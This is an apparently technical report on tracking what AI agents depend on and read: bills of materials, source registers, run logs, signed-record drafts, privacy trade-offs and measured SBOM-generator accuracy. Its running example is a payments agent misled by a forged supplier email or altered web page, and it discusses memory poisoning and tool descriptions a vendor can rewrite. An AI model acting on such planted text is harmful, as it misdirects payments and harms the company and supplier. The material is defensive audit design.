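An ABOM would not include a server that the agent connects to after the ABOM is written. In *Agentic AI and the Software Supply Chain*, Alhanahnah proposes a Context Bill of Materials that would track dependencies as they form. A dependency can form when a prompt leads the agent to choose a tool, when that tool loads code or contacts a service, or when a message to another agent brings in that agent's dependencies.

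Alhanahnah compares this with dynamic class loading in ordinary software. Developers choose most of a program's code when they build it, but some programming languages let a running program load another unit of code, called a class, by name. The name may come from a settings file or user input, so reading the program beforehand doesn't always reveal what it will load. An attacker who controls the name may be able to choose which code the program loads.

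The comparison is only partly accurate. Classes pass through a loader, which can log each one and refuse any that are not on an approved list. The program around a language model can do the same with tool calls. But an agent's behavior can change without it loading anything new. It can open the same inbox with the same tool as yesterday and find a message that leads it to redirect a payment. Alhanahnah's examples of dependencies are tools, code, services and other agents, so it is unclear whether a message would count. The proposal is only an idea so far, with no schema or test that might settle the question.

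In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) describe a working system that inventories software alone. It uses three programs to compile the inventory before, during and at the end of a job. They call these programs agents, although the programs follow fixed rules and are not language models. Their "MCP" stands for Model-Container Profiler, not Model Context Protocol.

Before the job starts, the profiler records the operating system and the installed packages with their versions, and it probes further if the list looks less than 95% complete. While the job runs, a monitor named A2A records the modules and libraries that the program loads, along with any newly published vulnerabilities. The third program, AGNTCY, records a judgment about each known vulnerability. The system then merges the snapshots and computes one hash over the inventory, script, settings and output,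 so that an auditor can check which software produced which result.

AGNTCY uses the inventory to judge whether known flaws are exploitable. Suppose the inventory contains a PDF-reading library with a known flaw. AGNTCY checks whether the job ran the flawed part, whether the computing environment would block an attack, and whether someone has patched or disabled the feature. If the job never used the flawed part, the label is "Not Affected". If it did but a safeguard applies, the label is "Affected: Mitigated". If no safeguard applies, the label is "Affected: Requires Review", and if the evidence is inconclusive, it is "Under Investigation". A human reviewer sees the labels, but the system does not yet stop a job because of them.

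Radanliev and colleagues tested the system by running three data-analysis jobs, which included anonymizing data and training a model, and then repeating them from the saved records. They did the same with three older tools for reproducing computations.

| System | Output identical to the last byte | Output equal within a set tolerance | Software environment matched | Same vulnerability labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
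| Agentic AIBOM | 96.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| ReproZip | 72.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% | Not applicable |
| SciUnit | 68.5% | 91.2% | 71.4% | Not applicable |
| ProvStore | 22.6% | 57.8% | 18.3% | Not applicable |

The system used about 4% of processor time and less than 300 megabytes of memory. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favors it because the other tools serve different purposes. ProvStore, for example, stores descriptions of how data came about and does not try to rebuild an environment.

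The 100% for vulnerability labels means that the system gave the same labels when it repeated a job, so it would have scored 100% even if it had made the same mistake both times. The evidence on completeness is thinner. When the researchers switched off the profiler, the rate of missed components rose by 14%. They established what a job had really loaded by monitoring its imports, which is also how A2A works. Anything this monitoring missed would therefore be absent from both the inventory and the record used to check it.

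For the payments agent, the system would record details of the PDF-reading library but nothing about the bank account in the PDF. Its labels would also be hard to apply to text, because an auditor can only infer whether a model relied on the sentence about the new account, whereas a monitor can observe whether a program ran a particular function. Labels based on safeguards would be easier to apply. If a clerk has to phone the supplier before any payment to a changed account, the company can treat a forged notice as "mitigated" without knowing whether the model relied on it.

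### A register for the invoice agent

None of these formats covers all the sources in the invoice example, but a simple source register can. The invented register below records each source's owner, who can write to it, how often it changes and what the manufacturer could hash.

| Source | Owner | Who can write to it | How often it changes | What can be hashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts inbox | Head of accounts | Anyone who has the address | Every few minutes | Each message after it arrives |
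| Websites of listed suppliers | Purchasing manager | The supplier, its web host, and anyone who breaks into the site | Unpredictably | The text of each page as the agent receives it |
| Payment policy in the repository | Finance director | Three members of the finance team | A few times a year | Every saved version |
| Memory store | Employee who administers the agent | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | After many of the runs | Each note |
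| Payment tool's server | Head of IT | The vendor | Whenever the vendor chooses | The tool descriptions at the start of each run |

The inbox's owner has little control over its content, and neither does the head of IT, who is responsible for a tool whose description the vendor can rewrite. A register that listed only owners would make both sources look safer than they are.

How long an entry in the register stays accurate depends more on its column than on which source it describes. Suppose the manufacturer records a hash for every source. The inbox's hash may stop matching within minutes, when a new email arrives, and the memory store's hash will stop matching after the next run in which the agent saves a note. The supplier's page and the tool descriptions could change the same day or stay the same for months, and the manufacturer would not necessarily hear about a change. The policy file's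 hash will probably still match a month later. Nearly all the entries for owners and writers, including those for the inbox, should also still be accurate, unless someone changes jobs or the company changes its access rules. It therefore makes sense to keep owners and writers in the register and to put the hashes of fast-changing sources in a log.

The memory store is the hardest row to fill in correctly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, place long-term memory among the stable parts of an agent, next to its model and tools. Yet their Agent-BOM, a graph that links those parts to the events of a run, also has connections for actions that write to memory. A stranger who can't open the store can still send an email that the agent summarizes and saves there. So the true list of writers is longer than the list of people with a password:

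writers to memory = people with direct access + everyone who can write to a source the agent reads

Because the inbox is one of those sources, this again includes anyone who has the address.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry group, likewise describes memory as a kind of supply chain, with producers, versions and levels of trust. It recommends recording who wrote each entry and when, and linking the entry to the files that existed at the time so that a program can detect when it has gone stale. In the invoice case, a staleness check could have done harm, because comparing memory with the latest email would have marked the old but correct account number as outdated. A record of where each number came from would have been more helpful, because a number saved from an earlier successful payment deserves more trust than one in an unverified email.

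Origin labels alone do not protect an agent. AAIF reports a controlled test at the company Arcade.dev in which a warning that stored text came from another agent reduced one type of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. A payments agent that still failed in a third of such cases would need another safeguard.

### Listing sources before the agent chooses them

The main objection to a register is that an agent decides what to read while it works, and some of what it will read does not exist when the register is written, such as a forged notice that arrives two days later. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* similarly argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions by reading its code, because a model chooses them and composes their details as the agent runs. Li and colleagues add that a list of parts can't show how harmful text entered a run or what it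 led to.

This is true of individual items, but the manufacturer can still limit the classes of source. If the program lets the payments agent open only the five sources in the table, then whatever it reads on Wednesday will come through one of them. The company can also work out in advance who could get text in front of the agent:

people who can reach the agent = everyone who can write to at least one source it may read

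Because the inbox is on the list, this includes any stranger, and the manufacturer can act on that without predicting what any email will say. It could require the phone call for changed accounts. Or it could split the job between one agent that reads the mail and another that makes payments using only the policy and a supplier list that employees maintain. The split would protect the money only if a person checked whatever the first agent passed to the second, since a stranger's text could otherwise reach the paying agent in a summary.

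Such a limit becomes less useful as the classes get broader. An AI travel agent that has to search for hotels in Berlin needs "the web" on its register, so almost anyone could write what it reads. The objection holds for that agent, and only a record of the run will show which blog it read.

The limit also needs a program to enforce it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a way to do this without listing everything at the outset. The control system refuses any type of action that the customer has not defined and records the refusal. An employee can then review what the agent attempted and decide whether to allow it in future. If the manufacturer treated opening a new website as an undefined type of action, its register could grow as the agent found new suppliers.

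For an undefined action, the system stores the parameters' names but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. The purchasing manager would therefore learn that the agent had tried to open a web address, but not which one. To add a supplier's site to the register, the manufacturer would have to store at least the domain.

Enforcement also delays each request until the control system makes a decision, and if that system goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. Aurite AI says simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough when its actions are few and known in advance, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody else will need proof of what it did. The payments agent meets at most the first condition, because it deals with outside suppliers, and a supplier who hasn't received 4,200 euros will want proof. The manufacturer also shouldn't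 assume that a control works because its status looks normal. In Aurite AI's own system, a program meant to verify the log verified nothing for fifty days while its status read "ready". The manufacturer could test the control by regularly telling the agent to open a page that is not on the register and confirming that the attempt fails.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) offers some evidence that a list made beforehand is practical. Its format lists what an agent may access, remember and do, and includes trust labels for document sources and fields for how long memory lasts. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents, all of which fitted the schema. They also scored how well someone could reconstruct an incident from each agent's records. Agents built to search documents, whose main job is reading, did worst, averaging 21.0 points out of 100 compared with 34.6 for coding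 agents, although the sample is small.

In another test, Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes, such as adding a tool, extending how long memory lasts or turning off logging. Their program found all 33 and classified each one correctly. But they made the changes in the declarations, so the test shows only that the program can compare two versions of a declaration. If an employee connected a new server to the payments agent without updating the declaration, the program would find nothing because the two versions would be identical.

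## Recording what an agent reads during a run

A source register can limit what the payments agent may read, but only a record made during the run can show what the agent read before it paid 4,200 euros into the wrong account. The program around the model is the natural place to make that record because most tool results pass through it.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the agent checks the account number on the supplier's website. The table shows the stages of this read, from the model's request to the summary that later replaces the page.

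| Step | What happens | What the program should record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model asks the web tool for a page | An identifier for the call, the tool's name and the address |
| Fetch | The tool downloads the page or takes a stored copy, then extracts the text | The address that finally answered, and the age of the copy |
| Hash | The program computes a fingerprint of the extracted text | The hash, and the text itself if the company keeps snapshots |
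| Timestamp | The program notes when the text was ready for the model | The time of delivery, separately from the time of the fetch |
| Run identifier | The program ties the read to this invoice | The run's number, and the main agent's run if a sub-agent made the call |
| Insertion | The program adds the text to the context window | The text's position, and whether the program shortened it |
| Summary | A model condenses the session | The summary's own hash, and the identifiers of the items it replaced |

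The hash should cover the text the model receives, after the tool has stripped the layout and shortened the page. A hash of the original download could confirm a copy of the page, but it wouldn't show whether the model received a particular detail, such as an account number, because the tool may have cut that part.

A company can take these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for the records programs keep of their operations. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model and tool calls. A span is the record of one operation. The span for a tool call has fields for the call's identifier, the tool's name and description, the arguments and the result. A conversation identifier ties model calls to a session, and developers may add it to other spans.

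The arguments and the result are optional, however, and by default a program should record no content, because content is often large and sensitive. The web address is one of the arguments, so the default log omits it, though even an access log would include it. A company that kept the defaults would learn that its agent had fetched a page while handling the invoice, but not which page, unless another log held the address.

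For systems in daily use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text outside the span and putting a reference to it in the span. It has not yet decided how to write those references, and its conventions are still in development. The conventions also allow programs to shorten messages and to keep only a sample of spans. A sample is enough to identify slow tools, but it may omit a run that someone needs to investigate, such as one in which the agent paid the wrong account.

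### Levels of detail

Wang and colleagues' survey distinguishes seven sources of such records: instructions and user input, the model's stated reasoning, retrieval, tool use, memory, the environment in which the agent acts, and messages between agents. The records have six levels of detail. A run-level record might show that the agent handled a supplier's invoice on Tuesday. Records of steps and tool calls would show that it opened an email, a website and a policy. A parameter-level record would connect the account number in the payment call to the text that supplied it. The two finest levels link single claims or single words to their sources.

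The parameter level matters most when money has gone missing. If the manufacturer keeps snapshots, it can get a partial answer with little effort by searching them for the account number. The search would find the forged notice, but if the altered website contained the same number, it couldn't show which of the two the model had copied. The order of events wouldn't show this either, because one step can follow another without depending on it. Wang and colleagues leave time order out of the nine relations they define between parts of a run for this reason.

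They also consider how to tell whether a record is complete. Trace completeness would be the share of a run's events that appear in the record, which is close to coverage as defined here for sources. None of the works they surveyed has an agreed definition or a standard way to measure it, because nobody can count missing entries from the log itself. They suggest running the agent inside a test program that records everything and scoring the ordinary log against that record. The manufacturer could do this with a few dozen invented invoices, though the result would hold only for the routes those invoices used.

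No benchmark in the survey's catalog of 25 entries tests the whole chain from sources through tools and memory to the final action. Most systems that keep detailed records use them for one main purpose, such as debugging or blocking unsafe calls. The survey covers work reached by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may omit other work.

### Where the trail breaks

Summaries are the first weak point. When a model condenses a session, it produces new text, and the program can't observe which item each sentence came from. It can only list what was in the context window at the time:

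possible sources of a summary = every item in the context when the model wrote it

Suppose the payments agent reads 40 items and then writes a summary. The summary has 40 possible sources, even if its sentence about the new account came entirely from one email. If the agent reads 25 more items and summarizes again, the second summary has 65 possible sources. The list is correct but becomes less useful to an auditor as it grows. Wang and colleagues treat such links between items and summaries as candidates, meaning that an item may have contributed content but nobody has established that it did.

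Memories have the same problem and last longer. An agent might write "this supplier rarely changes its bank details" after reading six invoices, then retrieve that sentence months later in a run that includes none of them. If the program saved the sentence without its sources, a reviewer can examine only its wording. Wang and colleagues want each memory to include the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the evidence behind it, how the agent transformed that evidence, a level of confidence and a history of changes. They also want to separate facts copied from a document from conclusions the agent drew. The account number the payments agent saved in the spring would count as a copied fact, and the sentence about the supplier's habits as a conclusion.

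All seven memory systems that the survey compares support writing and retrieving memories at least partly, but none fully handles conflicting memories or fully checks a memory against its evidence. Security tools that track the flow of information do better at both. However, they work out what a memory influenced during the current session and don't keep the results after it ends.

If a sub-agent checked the supplier's website, the page may be recorded in the sub-agent's log rather than the main agent's. An auditor can connect it to the payment only if the two logs share an identifier and whoever runs the sub-agent has kept its log.

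Some reads never reach the log. *Harnessing Agent Skills* turned its recommendations into checks and applied them to two agent programs, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent. The checks exposed a route through the shell that the rules for the file tools did not cover. A log attached only to the file tools would miss reads made through that route. Logging the shell as well helps only partly. If an agent runs a script that opens 30 invoices and prints a total, the log shows only the command and the total. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add records by hand for tools that automatic logging misses, but someone must first notice that a tool is missing.

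### A bill of materials for one run

*Harnessing Agent Skills* also proposes a record for a narrower kind of source, the skill. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. The manufacturer might write one on how to verify a supplier's bank details. Unlike a list of installed skills, the proposed Runtime Skill Bill of Materials, or Skill-BOM, would show which skills the agent used to pay a particular invoice and which version of each.

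The record of each run lists the skills that the program offered to the model, the ones selected and loaded, and the ones excluded or unavailable. It also gives their versions and origins and links permission decisions to the actions they allowed. Listing offered skills separately from loaded ones is useful because many programs first show the model only a skill's name and short description. The model has then read something about the skill even if it never opens the instructions.

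The program can write the list during the run as a separate document, or someone can reconstruct it later from the logs of the loader, the configuration and the run itself. Writing it during the run adds a little work every time, while reconstruction takes none until there is a dispute but is possible only if all the logs survive and use the same identifiers. Suppose the loader's log shows that the agent loaded the bank-details skill at 10:02, and the repository shows that someone changed the skill at 10:00. If the loader didn't record a version, nobody can tell whether the agent received the new text or an older copy.

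More faithful attribution therefore requires more links between systems, and the paper acknowledges that this makes collecting and matching the evidence more work. It also warns that incomplete records can create false assurance. For example, a list of three skills looks complete even if the agent read a fourth through the shell.

The full Skill-BOM is a design that the researchers based on a review of 36 systems and 51 papers, and some of its parts already exist. Snowflake's Cortex Agents, for example, record the selected skill with its input and result, and the configuration identifies where the skill is stored. When the researchers compared eight systems with their recommended architecture, 14 of the 15 ratings of "partial" or "unestablished" concerned evidence and feedback. Developers had evidently worked more on supplying and controlling skills than on recording their use.

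### Fixing the selection before the run

Zhang and colleagues designed Memorix to make the delivery of memory files to a model more predictable. A program fixes the set of files before the run and gives the set an identifier, so the record of the run can be as short as that identifier. Many current memory systems instead search their store for text resembling the task, so two related tasks can receive different notes. In a test of three such systems, MemOS delivered 79% of the shared memory to every related task at the first attempt, OpenViking 63% and Mem0 58%.

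Another of their experiments shows why a list of a project's files is a poor guide to what reached the agent. They gave agents nine tasks, each of which required one particular rule, and delivered the same rules in different ways. On three of the tasks, Claude Code followed the rule in all four runs when the rule file was named CLAUDE.md, but in none after they renamed it AGENTS.md. They conclude that the version they tested ignored the renamed file, which an inventory of the repository would still have listed.

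An auditor also could not have inferred from the agents' behavior what they had read. The agents broke the same rule in every setup, including those where the file had demonstrably reached them. On two other tasks, the model complied without having seen the rules.

Memorix stores every file under a SHA-256 hash of its content, so an edit creates a new object and keeps the old one. A selection of file versions gets its own identifier. Several selections can be combined into one project folder, called an Environment, which also gets an identifier. If a run logs that identifier, anyone with the store can later rebuild the same folder. This would show which wording of the manufacturer's payment policy was in force.

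The identifier would not show that the agent opened the policy, because the agent browses the folder with ordinary file tools. It is closer to a very exact source register than to an access log, so the manufacturer would still have to log the file reads.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a fixed selection also helps agents do their work. On 99 programming tasks, the agent solved 64.6% with Memorix, 59.6% with MemOS and 44.4% with no memory. The five-task lead over MemOS came entirely from one project, SymPy, where the agent solved 57.7% of tasks with Memorix and between 30.8% and 34.6% with the three other memory systems. In a second test, the agent had to write code for a specified version of a software library.

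| Result | Memorix | OpenViking | Mem0 | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, 99 programming tasks | 64.6% | 57.6% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| Solved, 212 library-version tasks | 68.4% | 53.3% | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| Received only the right version's documents | 100% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Time to build the memory | 2.2 hours | 8.4 hours | 27.2 hours | 84.5 hours |
| Disk space | 0.53 GiB | 0.73 GiB | 1.06 GiB | 11.8 GiB |

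The perfect score on the version tasks is partly due to the setup. Before each task, an agent chose a suitable Environment, to imitate a user preparing the project, while the other systems had to search a store that held every version. Fixing the selection added little cost. Building the memory and running all 99 programming tasks cost $9.83 in model fees, compared with $8.80 with no memory.

These tests measured success and cost, and nobody tried to use the result to audit a run. The method also assumes that an agent needs roughly the same material each time. This is true of the payment policy but not of the accounts inbox, because a selection made yesterday can't include an email that arrives today.

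### Drafts for signed records

A supplier who suspects the manufacturer of altering its access log will not trust a log that the manufacturer writes and stores itself. Several recent proposals use digital signatures to address this, though none of those described here is a standard. The proposals are Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. An author can post a draft without the IETF's approval, and each version expires after at most six months.

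Bondar (2026), in *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, would certify the organizations that supply data. Each would pass an audit, receive a certificate and sign every response it sends. A logging layer between the agent and its sources would then handle each tool call in eight steps:

1. Log the outgoing query.
2. Look up the source in a registry.
3. Send the query on.
4. Receive the signed response.
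5. Check the signature and the certificate.
6. Assemble the proof.
7. Add an entry to the log.
8. Deliver the response to the agent, or reject it.

Every log entry contains the exact query and response and the hash of the previous entry. If the employee who administers the agent changed an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. That employee could still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onward. Bondar recommends regularly sending the latest hash to a log outside the company, which would help expose such a change.

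The draft defines four levels. Level 0 means no record. Level 1 requires a log of sources and responses, which the manufacturer could set up by itself. Level 2 adds signatures from the sources, so the supplier's website would have to take part. At level 3, the agent has no direct network access and every outside read has to pass through the logging layer. The log would then include a web page downloaded through the shell, but not a file already on the agent's machine.

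Certification would probably not have prevented the loss of the 4,200 euros. If a fraudster had altered the supplier's page, the supplier's server would have signed the altered text, and the draft explicitly leaves false data from a registered source out of scope. The draft does identify a subtler danger, which is that an agent with write access to a registered source can save its own guess there and read it back with a valid signature. A formal check of the design found this loop in three steps. A memory store is such a source, so at level 3 the draft requires read-only access or an equivalent safeguard. This version of the draft expired on 2 September 2026.

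*Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026) covers only memory. In this draft, the component that retrieves memories signs a record of exactly what it passed on: the items in order, a hash of each one, a hash of the whole text, and a count of the items it left out for each of four reasons. The record doesn't identify the excluded items, to protect privacy, so an auditor might learn that one note was dropped for lack of space, but not which one.

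The record also lists what it doesn't establish, including whether the model used the text and whether any action followed from it. Ferro and Schrock add that a signed record can perfectly preserve poisoned content. Two separately written programs have produced identical records for a test example, which shows the format is precise enough to implement. The draft is labeled experimental and expires on 4 February 2027.

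*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) addresses the missing connection between an agent's memory and its actions. It builds on the capsule, defined in another draft as a signed record of what an agent did or was prevented from doing. Rampalli proposes adding a reference to the permission for the action, a hash representing the agent's memory at the time, and a statement of whether the decision relied on quarantined memories, meaning ones that came from somewhere other than the user. In the draft's example, a belief from a quarantined tool response triggers a payment, which an ordinary capsule would record as a normal payment.

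In the invoice case, this might reveal the problem if the agent had first saved the forged notice to memory. The draft relies on labels that a program attaches when it writes a memory, so it is unclear whether the draft would cover an email that the agent read and acted on in the same run. Rampalli also warns that a reference proves nothing until someone follows it, and that a program that records false information can still produce a tamper-evident record. The draft is informational and expires on 6 January 2027.

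A fourth proposal, the IETF's *PAMSPEC* (2026), is also based on the premise that a context window is temporary and can't serve as the authoritative record of an agent's memory. It would keep memory separately, under explicit rules on provenance and deletion. The proposal expires on 20 January 2027.

### What full copies cost

Signed or not, a record has to contain either the text or a hash of it. Assume a company with 1,000 agents, each of which reads 200 items a day at 20 kilobytes an item:

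items: 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 a day

text: 200,000 × 20 KB = 4 GB a day, or about 1.5 TB a year

hashes: 200,000 × 32 bytes = 6.4 MB a day, or about 2.3 GB a year

The hashes take up 625 times less space than the text, but a year of text would still fit on one ordinary hard disk. Saving the model's entire input at every call takes more space, since each input repeats everything before it. With 40 calls that each add a 20 KB item, the saved inputs total 20 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 16.4 MB, but contain only 0.8 MB of distinct text. Storing each item once and recording which items each input contained takes less space.

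The drawback of storing only a hash is that it can confirm what the agent read only if somebody has kept a copy. If the supplier's page has changed and nobody has the old version, the hash shows that today's page differs from the one the agent read, but not whether someone changed the account number or corrected a spelling mistake. Even a different line ending produces a different hash, which is why Ferro and Schrock forbid programs to tidy the text before hashing it.

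A sensible compromise is to log different amounts for different sources. The payment policy has a version history, so its log entry needs only a version number and a hash. The supplier's page and the payment tool's description have no history the manufacturer can rely on, so the manufacturer should keep their text. The emails are harder because a clerk may delete them from the inbox, but they also contain the most personal information.

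### The conflict with privacy

Privacy is a bigger obstacle to recording what an agent reads than disk space. An accounts inbox, for example, holds names, bank details and perhaps a supplier's explanation that its bookkeeper is ill. An auditor would like a full copy of what the agent read, but the GDPR requires organizations to keep no more personal data than their purpose needs, and in many cases it gives people a right to have their data deleted. If a clerk deletes the email about the bookkeeper, a copy may remain in the log, and a sentence from it may remain in the agent's memory. Where logging duties apply, they are a reason to keep more data.

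The technical proposals also differ on whether to keep the raw text. Bondar describes an append-only log that stores exact responses, while Ferro and Schrock advise against keeping raw text in logs unless operations require it. Memorix marks a deleted file as deleted but keeps its content, because a later investigation might need to rebuild an old selection.

One partial remedy is to keep hashes, times and identifiers in the permanent log and put the text in a separate store with stricter access and a deletion date. Deleting the text leaves the chain of hashes intact, but investigators may need the text for a problem that surfaces after the deletion date. The supplier complained within a week, but the account number in the agent's memory dated from the spring, and its source might already have been deleted. The right to deletion has exceptions, including one for legal claims, so the manufacturer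 could probably keep the forged notice during the dispute, though that wouldn't justify keeping every other email.

Encryption can be used to delete text from copies that are hard to reach, such as backups. In *The Sovereign AI Horizontal Memory (SAIHM) Protocol*, a draft that expired on 28 November 2026, Jackson (2026) proposes encrypting each unit of an agent's memory separately and erasing it by destroying the key, which makes the text unreadable. With a separate key for every item, the company in the storage example would have to manage 200,000 new keys a day, and accidentally losing one would destroy evidence. Destroying a key also leaves the text readable in any summary that repeats it elsewhere.

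Hashes can leak information too. If a stored note consists of a known phrase and a ten-digit account number, anyone who has its hash can try all ten billion numbers, which takes a modern graphics card seconds. Rampalli recommends adding a random value, called a salt, to the note before hashing it. The salt prevents such guessing only if it stays secret, and the company has to keep it and give it to the auditor, who can't check a copy without it.

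Masking personal details before storage has a more direct drawback. A log with every account number blacked out would be safer to share, but it couldn't show where the agent got a wrong number. Wang and colleagues note that selective disclosure can remove the material a verifier needs. They suggest protecting only the structure of a record, meaning its items, links and order. An outsider could then detect a missing or rearranged entry without seeing any email. But the structure can itself expose private information. If a log shows that a personnel agent opened a page about a particular illness while handling one employee's leave, the page's address is enough to reveal the employee's illness.

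Recording which texts came from which can also help protect privacy. When the bookkeeper asks the manufacturer to delete her data, the manufacturer has to find the email, the summary that mentions her illness and any memory the agent wrote from either. Without that record, it can search for her name, but it will miss a note that says only that the supplier's invoices may be late because of an illness.

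## How accurate automatically generated inventories are

Researchers have measured how well programs can list the code inside a piece of software. The results vary widely, and the same tool can find every library in one project and none in another. Listing what an agent reads is harder, because developers record most of the libraries they use, but nobody can list an agent's emails before they arrive. The results for code are therefore the best available test of an easier version of the problem.

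### Precision and recall

Suppose the payments agent's software contains 50 libraries, and a tool produces an SBOM with 40 entries, 30 of which match libraries in the software.

precision = correct entries ÷ all entries = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

recall = correct entries ÷ all true items = 30 ÷ 50 = 60%

The ten wrong entries may lead the security team to waste time investigating flaws in libraries that the agent doesn't contain. The 20 missing libraries are more dangerous. If someone finds a flaw in one of the 50 libraries, and each is equally likely to have it, a search of the SBOM has a 40% chance of missing it.

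Recall is the same measure as coverage, applied to libraries instead of context sources. The independent account it requires is called the ground truth.

### One tool, two languages

For code, a lockfile can supply the ground truth. Developers name the libraries they want in a file called the manifest, often with a loose version such as "2.0 or later". An installer then picks exact versions, adds any other libraries those depend on, and writes the full list to the lockfile.

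In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) generated fresh lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects on GitHub. They ran three widely used SBOM tools on the projects and calculated the share of each lockfile's libraries that the tools listed.

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust | With the lockfile removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% | An empty list |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% | An empty list |
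| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% | Nearly complete for JavaScript if the project installs; 3.2% for Rust |

The low JavaScript figures look worse than they are because Syft and Trivy often leave out development dependencies, such as testing tools, which developers use but do not ship to customers. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 libraries that ship and none of the 4,930 that don't. That list is complete for a customer who wants to know what is running on its servers, but a security team worried about an attack on the developers' own machines would be missing about two thirds of the libraries.

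However, the tools don't apply this rule consistently. Syft includes development dependencies for projects that use certain other JavaScript installers. Trivy sometimes removes a development dependency but keeps a library that only this dependency needed, and lists that library as one the project's developers had chosen. A reader can't tell from the finished list which rule the tool followed.

The empty lists are a more serious problem. When Syft and Trivy don't find a lockfile, they produce an SBOM with no components and give no warning. Many library projects deliberately leave the lockfile out of their repositories. Someone checking an SBOM for a flawed library could take the empty list as proof that the program contains no libraries.

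### Why declarations matter

SBOM tools mostly read records left by developers and installers, so they work well for languages whose projects have exact records. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) compared GitHub's built-in SBOM generator with three other tools on 10,000 projects in ten languages. For 600 of the projects, they also determined which libraries were actually present. They installed the Python projects and recorded the result, used the standard Java build tool to work out each Java project's libraries, and read the JavaScript projects' lockfiles.

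| Tool | Python: precision, recall | Java: precision, recall | JavaScript: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 33.7%, 57.3% | 46.8%, 38.2% | 88.2%, 86.7% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4%, 66.4% | 79.3%, 98.4% | 87.9%, 80.3% |
| Trivy | 20.3%, 32.3% | 55.7%, 54.9% | 65.1%, 26.5% |
| Syft | 13.2%, 34.1% | 55.7%, 36.9% | 63.8%, 40.0% |

The JavaScript recall of Syft and Trivy is close to what Prado and colleagues measured, which makes both results more credible. But the JavaScript sample included only projects with a lockfile, so the good scores in the last column apply to well-documented projects.

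Python projects often work without a complete record of their libraries and versions. A developer can install a library by hand and use it without naming it in any file, or name it without a version. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 entries for Python libraries that GitHub's tool had listed without a version. In 62% of cases, the developers had listed the library in the usual requirements file without a version. In the rest, the library was not in that file.

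They conclude that loose declarations are the main cause, rather than the tool. But a better tool can make up for some of what developers leave out. Microsoft's tool gave the right version for 69.8% of the Python libraries it correctly found, compared with 21.6% for GitHub's.

A missing version number can also hide other information. If a library's version is missing, GitHub's tool omits everything the library depends on, and it supplied license information only for entries with an exact version. Vulnerability searches also become less precise. Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a public database for version 77.0.3 of the Python library setuptools and found two known vulnerabilities. The same search without the version number returned six, and a user would not know which of them applied.

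For Python, GitHub's tool listed the most components on average, but Microsoft's tool produced shorter lists with higher precision and recall. A manufacturer comparing two inventories of its agent's sources therefore can't assume that the longer one is better.

### What counts as the truth

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the ground truth for *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* by hand. Two of the researchers read the dependency declarations in 100 small Python projects and traced every import statement. They found 660 packages, 74.4% of which had no declared version.

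They tested six tools against this list. The highest recall was 58.5%, for a GitHub tool that produced usable SBOMs for only 36 of the 100 projects. No tool gave the right supplier or the right license for even 20% of the packages it found. Yet all six filled in every field that the SBOM formats require, so they would have passed a check of the format alone.

The two Python tests rank GitHub's and Microsoft's tools in opposite order.

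| Result on Python projects | GitHub | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, judged by what the project's files declare or import | 73.8% | 14.5% |
| Precision, judged by what an installation contains | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| Recall, judged by what the project's files declare or import | 58.5% | 24.4% |
| Recall, judged by what an installation contains | 57.3% | 66.4% |
| Correct versions, judged by the files | 64.3% | 11.1% |
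| Correct versions, judged by the installation | 21.6% | 69.8% |

Much of the reversal probably comes from how the studies define a correct answer. If a project names a library without a version, Wang, Wu and colleagues count a tool as right only if it also leaves the version blank, while Bhuiyan and colleagues count it as right only if it gives the version that an installer picks. A tool that works out the installed version is therefore counted as wrong in the first study and right in the second. The studies also used different samples and tool versions, and obtained GitHub's lists in different ways.

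The same choice arises with agents, because a list can match an agent's configuration but still be wrong about what the agent read in a particular run.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also compared the tools with one another on 3,287 projects. On average, the packages that both tools in a pair listed made up only 7.84% of the longer list for C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java, even after the researchers corrected for some differences in naming. They repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools, and agreement was no better. A tool run on the same projects a year apart matched its own earlier list only about half the time. A company that updates its SBOM tool may see hundreds of changes in its inventory of unchanged software.

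### Generators for AI models

Measurements of AIBOM generators mostly show how many fields a tool fills in, and reveal much less about whether the content is correct. In the largest test, reported in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Their generator, from the security organization OWASP, also scores each AIBOM's completeness out of 100, and the average score was 54.31.

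The score combines five categories with different weights. Multiplying each weight by the average share of fields filled gives:

20 × 100% (required fields) + 20 × 40% (metadata) + 20 × 81.75% (basic facts about the model) + 30 × 19.51% (documentation) + 10 × 68.02% (links) ≈ 57

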